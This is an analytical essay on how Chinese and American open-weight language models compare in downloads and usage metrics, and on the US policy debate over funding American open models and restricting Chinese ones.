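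Counting rules explain more of the difference. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table for new models in 2025 that gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. The table gives individual users only 13.9%, compared with 33.8% in Longpre and colleagues' figures. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring review, put Chinese models at 41% of the past year's downloads and confirmed that China had passed the United States in both monthly and overall downloads. The size of the lead depends heavily on the method, but all these counts put China first. They also all draw on Hugging Face's records, and four of its employees co-wrote the Longpre paper. The counts are a good check on Lambert and Brand's arithmetic, but they are weak evidence of whether downloads reflect use.

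### Qwen and its small models

Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, or about 82%. The other Chinese developers together had roughly 210 million, less than a third of the American total. The American total also depends heavily on one family of models, Llama, which had 476 million downloads and which Meta had stopped updating. China passed the United States in downloads largely because Qwen overtook Llama, which it did in September 2025 with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million.

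Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The six range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, so a researcher can run them on a single graphics card. Small models are also common in automated tests for the same reason, which inflates their download counts.

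Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's most downloaded model, had 11.7 million downloads by 23 May 2026, compared with 108 million for the smallest Qwen3 model. In early 2026 Lambert wrote in Interconnects that adoption of models from newer developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Nvidia looked like "a rounding error". DeepSeek is the exception among makers of very large models, with 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters.

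China's lead in adoption and its lead in capability come mostly from different models. K2 supported Lambert's claim that Chinese laboratories were nearing the frontier, but it had almost nothing to do with the crossover two weeks later. A good American model that runs on one machine might therefore win back more researchers than a trillion-parameter rival to Kimi. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model had 68.3 million downloads by late May, the most of any model between 10 and 50 billion parameters.

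### Adjusting for size and age

Raw totals favour small models and old ones, so Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM). They sort models into seven size classes and compare each with others in its class at the same age:

RAM = a model's downloads after t days ÷ the tenth-highest count in its size class after t days.

A score above 1 means a model has more downloads than the tenth-most-downloaded model in its size class had at the same age. The comparison uses tenth place because one extremely popular model would distort an average. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after seven days, while the tenth-highest count for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters at that age was about 24,000, so it scored about 7. That was a strong launch, though DeepSeek's small text-recognition model scored 12.7 in the same class.

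The scores for two Kimi models and the larger gpt-oss model, with downloads in brackets, are:

| Model (size class) | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (over 250 billion) | 1.47 (90,000) | 1.77 (385,000) | 1.01 (1.1 million) | 1.29 (1.4 million) |
| Kimi K2.5 (over 250 billion) | 1.64 (100,000) | 6.43 (1.4 million) | 9.55 (10.4 million) | not yet reached |
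| gpt-oss-120b (100–250 billion) | 19.19 (429,000) | 13.09 (2.7 million) | 21.68 (10.3 million) | 20.31 (21.5 million) |

Lambert and Brand take the high scores of gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super as a sign that American models are relatively popular. This needs some care because gpt-oss-120b has weak competition in its class. Dividing downloads by scores gives a tenth-place count of about 475,000 downloads after 90 days, compared with 1.1 million in the class above. Kimi K2.5 is far larger and harder to run than gpt-oss-120b and had slightly more downloads after 90 days, but its score is less than half as high. RAM is therefore a poor way to compare countries that specialise in different model sizes, though it is fair within a class.

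A weak start can also mislead. DeepSeek V3.2 scored about 0.5 throughout its first 90 days, in which it had 648,000 downloads. By 23 May, less than three months later, it had 16 million and ranked fourth in its class. Developers may have taken it up late, or an automated system may have begun downloading it repeatedly, which would raise the count in the same way.

### Was K2 a slower DeepSeek moment?

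Lambert correctly predicted that K2 would not repeat the shock of January 2025. He expected it to spread through developers instead. Nature and Bloomberg covered the release, and Nature's headline used the phrase "another DeepSeek moment", but Nvidia's value did not fall as it had that January.

Lambert's early evidence of developer interest was that K2 had overtaken Grok 4 on OpenRouter. This was a real but small sign. K2 uses fewer tokens per request than a reasoning model like Grok 4, so its lead in tokens probably understates its lead in requests. But xAI's customers could also use Grok through the company's own products, and a few days of traffic on one marketplace shows that developers were trying K2 without showing whether they kept using it.

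Later downloads suggest that most did not adopt it long-term, at least through Hugging Face. No version of the original K2 is among the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters in Lambert and Brand's May list. The tenth has 3.8 million downloads, so each version of the original K2 had fewer after ten months. DeepSeek R1 had 24.8 million.

K2 Thinking did not change this. CAISI found that a month after release, it had been downloaded 10% as often as R1 and less than 5% as often as gpt-oss at the same age. Lambert and Brand's figures give it about 14% of the larger gpt-oss model's downloads at 30 days, so CAISI probably counted the smaller gpt-oss model too. K2 Thinking had beaten gpt-oss on nearly all of CAISI's benchmarks, so better scores were not enough to win more downloads. Lambert likewise wrote in Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* (2026) that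 benchmark scores are not what makes open models succeed.

Kimi K2.5 fits the idea of a slower moment much better. It started at about the same level as K2 Thinking in January 2026, then kept gaining on its class for three months and ended with more than nine times as many downloads as K2 Thinking had at the same age. Lambert had expected roughly this spread among developers from K2, but it came half a year later, with K2.5.

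### The forecast of an American recovery

In his mid-2026 bets, Lambert predicted that the United States would "slowly regain ground" in open-model adoption from early 2027. He thought the "second derivative" had already shifted, meaning China's lead was still growing but no longer speeding up. His examples of American progress were Google's Gemma 4, which he called "a wild success", Nvidia's Nemotron and the startup Arcee AI.

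He did not name a measure, and whether he turns out to be right could depend on which one is used. China's lead in cumulative downloads will keep growing as long as Chinese models get more downloads each month than American ones, even if the American share rises steadily. Monthly downloads or new derivatives would show an American recovery much sooner. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*, from August 2026, announced daily updates of the comparison between the two countries.

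Some evidence suggests that China's growth has stopped accelerating. The Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research found that developers added a steady 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. Google was second with 82,506 derivatives, a little over half of Qwen's total. American newcomers had far fewer downloads than Qwen. Between August 2025 and late March 2026, Nvidia had 30.7 million, Ai2 14.8 million and IBM 8.6 million, while Qwen had 153.6 million in February alone.

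Newer download figures are hard to compare. Rai reported that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta since January. The Qwen figure probably comes from Alibaba and works out at 500 million a month, over three times Lambert and Brand's count for February. It may include other kinds of model or downloads from other websites. The ranking is believable, but the size of Qwen's lead is not reliable. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), also from August, judged that recent American releases had generally not matched Kimi K3's scale or its appeal to developers.

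OpenRouter's figures suggest that American models have not recovered so far. In the week to 13 September, Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens and American models 21.8 trillion, according to *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), by the Chinese news service Yicai Global. In the week to 22 November, the figures were 111.16 trillion and 19.21 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The ratio of Chinese to American volume rose from 2.8 to 5.8 in those ten weeks. In the last week, American volume rose by almost 30% and Chinese volume fell by 6.7%, but one week is too short to establish a reversal.

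The November totals cover only the nine most-used models, both open and closed, and leave out almost 80 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash supplied 72% of the Chinese total, so much of the lead could disappear if developers moved to another model. Yicai Global adds that foreign models remain highly competitive in the tasks customers pay most for, and that Chinese developers have had trouble turning their traffic into revenue.

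## The American policy response and the dispute over open models

Lambert's K2 post ended with a call for funding but gave no sums or targets. He had set those out ten days earlier in *The American DeepSeek Project*, also on Interconnects, and he revised them on 4 August 2025 when he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). American companies have since released many more open-weight models. Officials and members of Congress have looked for ways to stop or discourage Americans from using Chinese ones, but Lambert opposes outright bans.

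### What Lambert asked for

The American DeepSeek Project's single goal was a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek V3 and R1 by July 2027. Lambert put the cost at $100–500 million, most of it for computing. He defined the goal by scale because he expected training methods to keep improving, so a model of V3's size would be far better than V3 by then. He wanted fully open models to reach the level that closed models had reached in 2025, not to match the best closed models of 2027.

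The ATOM Project was more urgent but less strict about openness. Lambert recommended that the United States maintain at least one laboratory focused on open models, with 10,000 or more leading AI chips, and he wanted results within 6–12 months. He called the release of training data and code the "best outcome" but did not require it. A company that publishes only weights could therefore satisfy the ATOM Project without advancing the original goal. He also warned against spreading the money over many small projects, because none would have enough chips in one place to train a leading model.

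His main reason was that researchers work on the models they can study. In the Interconnects post that launched ATOM, he pointed out that most research on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, then the most exciting topic in the field, used Alibaba's Qwen models. He feared that the next breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind all leading language models, would come from Chinese models and ideas. The Qwen example is good evidence of which models researchers use, but weaker evidence of which country benefits. Laboratories in any country can use published ideas, so American open research would help Chinese laboratories too. For example, academics introduced a design called Gated DeltaNet in late 2024, and by mid-2026 Moonshot and Alibaba were both using related designs.

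Lambert also argued that people need models they can trust, and that a few closed companies should not control a technology as basic as electricity. But he wrote that "the corporations will win" and that open alternatives could only limit the extent of their victory.

### What the government did

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, nine days after the K2 post. The plan has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. Semafor singled out a proposal to improve the market for computing power, possibly with spot and forward prices like those for commodities. That could make it easier for startups and universities to rent chips, but it would not provide 10,000 chips to a single open laboratory. Lambert described the plan's comments on open models as "limited"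 in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*.

The post came too late to have much influence on the plan, but Lambert's earlier advocacy may have had some. He had co-written Ai2's official comment on the plan and talked privately with White House staff. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan*, written by someone who had pressed the same issue alongside Lambert, calls it encouraging that the issue appears so near the front of the plan.

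In August 2025, the National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to fully open models at Ai2. The total of $152 million is near the bottom of Lambert's range for the American DeepSeek Project and well short of what ATOM required. At the $30,000 per chip that Lambert had used for V3, it would buy about 5,000 chips, with nothing left for salaries or electricity.

### What American companies released

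OpenAI released gpt-oss the day after ATOM's launch, so the campaign cannot have prompted it. Other American releases followed, and the table compares the sizes of five of them with DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters.

| Model | Developer and date | Total parameters | Share of V3's size | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, August 2025 | 117 billion | 17% | Weights |
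| Olmo 3 | Ai2, November 2025 | 32 billion | 5% | Weights, data, code and records |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, January 2026 | 400 billion | 60% | Weights |
| Beam | Reflection AI, October 2026 | 501 billion | 75% | Weights |
| Ergo | Amazon, December 2026 | About 1 trillion | 149% | Weights, under a revenue-sharing licence |

Olmo 3 is the only fully open model in the table and by far the smallest. Comparing its total size with V3's understates Ai2's progress, because Olmo 3 uses all its parameters for every token, while V3 uses only 37 billion. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on just under 6 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb for training compute, training it took about a third as many operations as training V3.

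Nvidia comes closer to Lambert's goal than most large companies, because it publishes much of the training data and the methods for its Nemotron models. But it leaves out data it has no right to redistribute, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole training run. When Nvidia announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, it promised a version with about 500 billion parameters. In early December 2026, with seven months left, no American developer had clearly met the two-year target.

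The United States probably already has the kind of well-equipped laboratory that ATOM calls for. Amazon and Nvidia each own far more than 10,000 leading chips, though open models are a small part of their business. Reflection AI, a startup, focuses on open models. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection. At Lambert's price, that would buy more than 25,000 chips. But Reflection may not stay independent, because Nvidia has reportedly considered hiring away its core team.

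Most of this money comes from companies with chips to sell. Nvidia earns more when more people run models on its hardware, whoever made the models, and Amazon also designs its own chips. Ergo surprised even Lambert because Amazon had closed its advanced AI laboratory in July 2026. Lambert said in *Podcast #21* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about long-term dependence on China. If so, competition from Chinese models did more to bring about Ergo than any campaign did.

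Lambert doubts that these releases will last. Ergo's licence requires some users to share revenue with Amazon and limits what they may do with the model. His co-host Florian Brand said that such licences are becoming common. Lambert said a crucial question is whether the licences earn enough to keep companies releasing models. Thinking Machines released its first Inkling model in mid-2026 and Inkling 2 Small in November. As a startup, it depends more on the answer than Amazon does.

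### The rival policy of restricting Chinese models

The government could also protect American developers by making Chinese models harder to use. In his July 2026 post on Kimi K3, Lambert quoted an Axios report that officials had considered such measures in 2025. According to the report, the Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, and the White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

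Adding the laboratories to the Entity List would probably not stop Americans from using their models, although an Axios source said it would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". The list requires American exporters to get a licence before they sell controlled technology to a listed company, and downloading a free model is not an export to its maker. Z.ai is already on the list under its other name, Zhipu, and Americans can still download its GLM models. Listing would hurt a laboratory mainly by cutting off its supplies, and would also discourage cautious American customers.

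An interagency panel later approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to a June report (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). The same month, the government put Alibaba on a separate list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*, 2026). That list mainly affects business with the Pentagon.

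The main proposals stood as follows in late 2026:

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List for DeepSeek | Require licences for exports to the company | Approved by a panel, then held back (June) |
| Hosting order | Make American hosts guarantee security and accept liability | Considered, not issued |
| China FIREWALL Act | Ban Chinese models, and software built on them, from federal agencies | Introduced on 1 October |
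| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Ban models from ten Chinese developers, and their derivatives, from the Defense Department | Not law in mid-October |
| Disclosure rule | Make companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | Under discussion (November) |

US officials had "stopped short" of punishing or restricting Chinese AI companies, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether even the disclosure rule had much support. The government has acted more readily on chips. In November it tightened restrictions on chip sales to data centres abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It also put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List for suspected chip diversion (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities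 to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

Two proposals in the table would affect American software companies as well as Chinese laboratories. A company that adapted Kimi for its own product, as the maker of Cursor did, could become unable to sell that product to the government. The defence bill would also cover models trained on a banned model's outputs. Officials would struggle to enforce that rule, because they cannot reliably tell from a model's weights whose text it was trained on.

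Distillation is one of the US government's main complaints. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy, but Lambert thinks it contributed little to Kimi K3. The volume alone is not enough to tell who is right. Even 50 billion tokens would be only 0.3% of the text Moonshot used for K2's main training run, but worked answers from a stronger model are most useful in the later stages of training, which need much less text.

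Some in Congress want to combine restrictions with investment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded in November that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covered an earlier bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

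Concern about American strategy had reached mainstream policy research by then. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Lambert had made much the same case 14 months earlier. Their argument is a reason to compete, but does not by itself support a ban. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had cited lower costs in urging lawmakers to preserve that access.

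### Can users trust Chinese models?

Lambert shares some of the security worries behind these proposals. In July 2025 he wrote that nobody could ever prove that a Chinese model would not leave vulnerabilities in the code it writes, though he thought this "very unlikely in the near future". Nobody could prove it of an American model released without its training data either. His argument therefore supports full openness more than American origin, and Ergo is not much better than Kimi in this respect.

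Censorship is easier to measure. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking questions on topics where the Chinese Communist Party has an official line, and measured what share of the party's talking points its answers matched. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. This matters more to a company that serves Chinese-speaking customers or summarises Chinese news than to an American company that uses the model in English for programming, which would rarely notice it.

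Lambert argued that further training cannot fix many of the practical problems with Chinese models. Some businesses disagree. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, its news agency, that it had "substantially retrained" a Qwen model to meet its standards for accuracy and neutrality, and that it runs the model on its own infrastructure. Running a model in-house keeps customers' data away from China, but it does not show whether the model has hidden behaviour.

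The House committees also fear dependence on Chinese models. They note that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it, so a cutoff would hurt it gradually, as its model fell behind newer ones. This risk justifies having an American alternative ready, but it is a weak reason to stop using the Chinese models now.

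### Attackers and defenders

Lambert objects to a ban mainly on security grounds. The best models from American companies have safeguards that make them refuse many cyber tasks, while anyone abroad can download a Chinese model and use it to look for weaknesses in American systems. If the government stopped American companies from using Chinese open models, law-abiding defenders would lose access to them while attackers could still use them.

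Recent attacks give some support to the first half of this argument. Hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the hackers used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American hosting rule would not have kept that tool from them.

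The second half of the objection depends on what else defenders can use. In the July cyber tests, the best American closed models, with some of their safeguards off, did much better than Kimi K3. A defender with approved access to such a model would lose little from a ban, but a small security firm without that access could lose a lot. Better American open models would reduce the loss, so the objection should weaken if Lambert gets the investment he wants. It is also weaker against narrower bills such as the China FIREWALL Act, which makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

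Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. A ban limited to sensitive government systems fits that view and avoids most of the harm to defenders that Lambert describes.

### The case against open release

Some objections apply to open models from any country. The simplest, which Altman gave when he delayed gpt-oss in July 2025, is that a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. The developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard or ban a customer. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts over suspected distillation, according to Zhou. Moonshot has no such power over someone who runs Kimi K3 on private machines.

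Safeguards built into an open model are also easy to remove, and K3's were already weak. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards did not stop K3 from trying to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks. K3 once broke through an entire simulated network, but that network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows a danger to small, poorly defended organisations more than to well-defended ones.

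Open models also reach dangerous capabilities soon after closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites the UK institute's July estimate that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber skills. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone could strip the Z.ai model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. Hedlin differs from the committees on what matters most, and wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

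After K3 came out, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but personally supports open models, objected on economic grounds that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. Lambert agreed, reasoning that cheap open models force closed laboratories to accept lower profit margins, which leaves them less money for the next model. He said investors also expect smaller long-run profits, so the laboratories find it harder to raise new funds.

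This objection is more awkward for Lambert than the safety ones, because he also wants American companies to keep making the best models. But it is a weak reason for the United States to hold back its own open models while Chinese ones remain available, because the Chinese models already push prices down. It is a better argument for keeping Chinese models out of the American market, which would benefit OpenAI.

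### Lambert's replies and his concession

Lambert accepts the slowdown and thinks it is good for society. He argues that it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities, while cheaper models spread the benefits of AI to more businesses and keep power from concentrating in a few labs. He does not expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

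In July 2026, he wrote that releasing Claude Mythos as an open-weight model that day would cause "relatively minor" harm. He admitted that this was a hard position to hold, because few public cyber tests existed and he trusted many people at Anthropic. The South Korean attacks suggest that weaker models can already do real damage, although the attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

In the same post, he conceded that far stronger models are coming and that it is an "incredibly safe equilibrium" if people can reach the best ones only through controlled, closed services for several months before similar open models appear. He thought that publishing the weights of a model that is alone at the frontier, as Mythos was when Anthropic announced it, would pose serious risks. This is a change from the ATOM launch, when he said that America's leading open models should be "the best models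 in the world". It fits much better with the older American DeepSeek Project, which aimed for 2025's capabilities in 2027.

The delay is useful only if people use the time. Lambert wants a crash programme to build the government's ability to test models, along with independent testers who have no financial stake in the results. He warned that heavy regulation of open models could lull people into thinking the problem was solved, when it would only delay the same capabilities. That is a fair warning about bans, but the gap of several months that he prefers also delays those capabilities.

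In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), published four days before K3's release, Lambert warned that government action could make open models a "permanent second class citizen". His fear of heavy regulation has not come true so far. By early December, Washington had not banned open models, and its most developed proposals covered only Chinese models in government use. Some policy writers would rather give American developers more legal protection. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), for example, proposes a safe harbour for those who release open weights.
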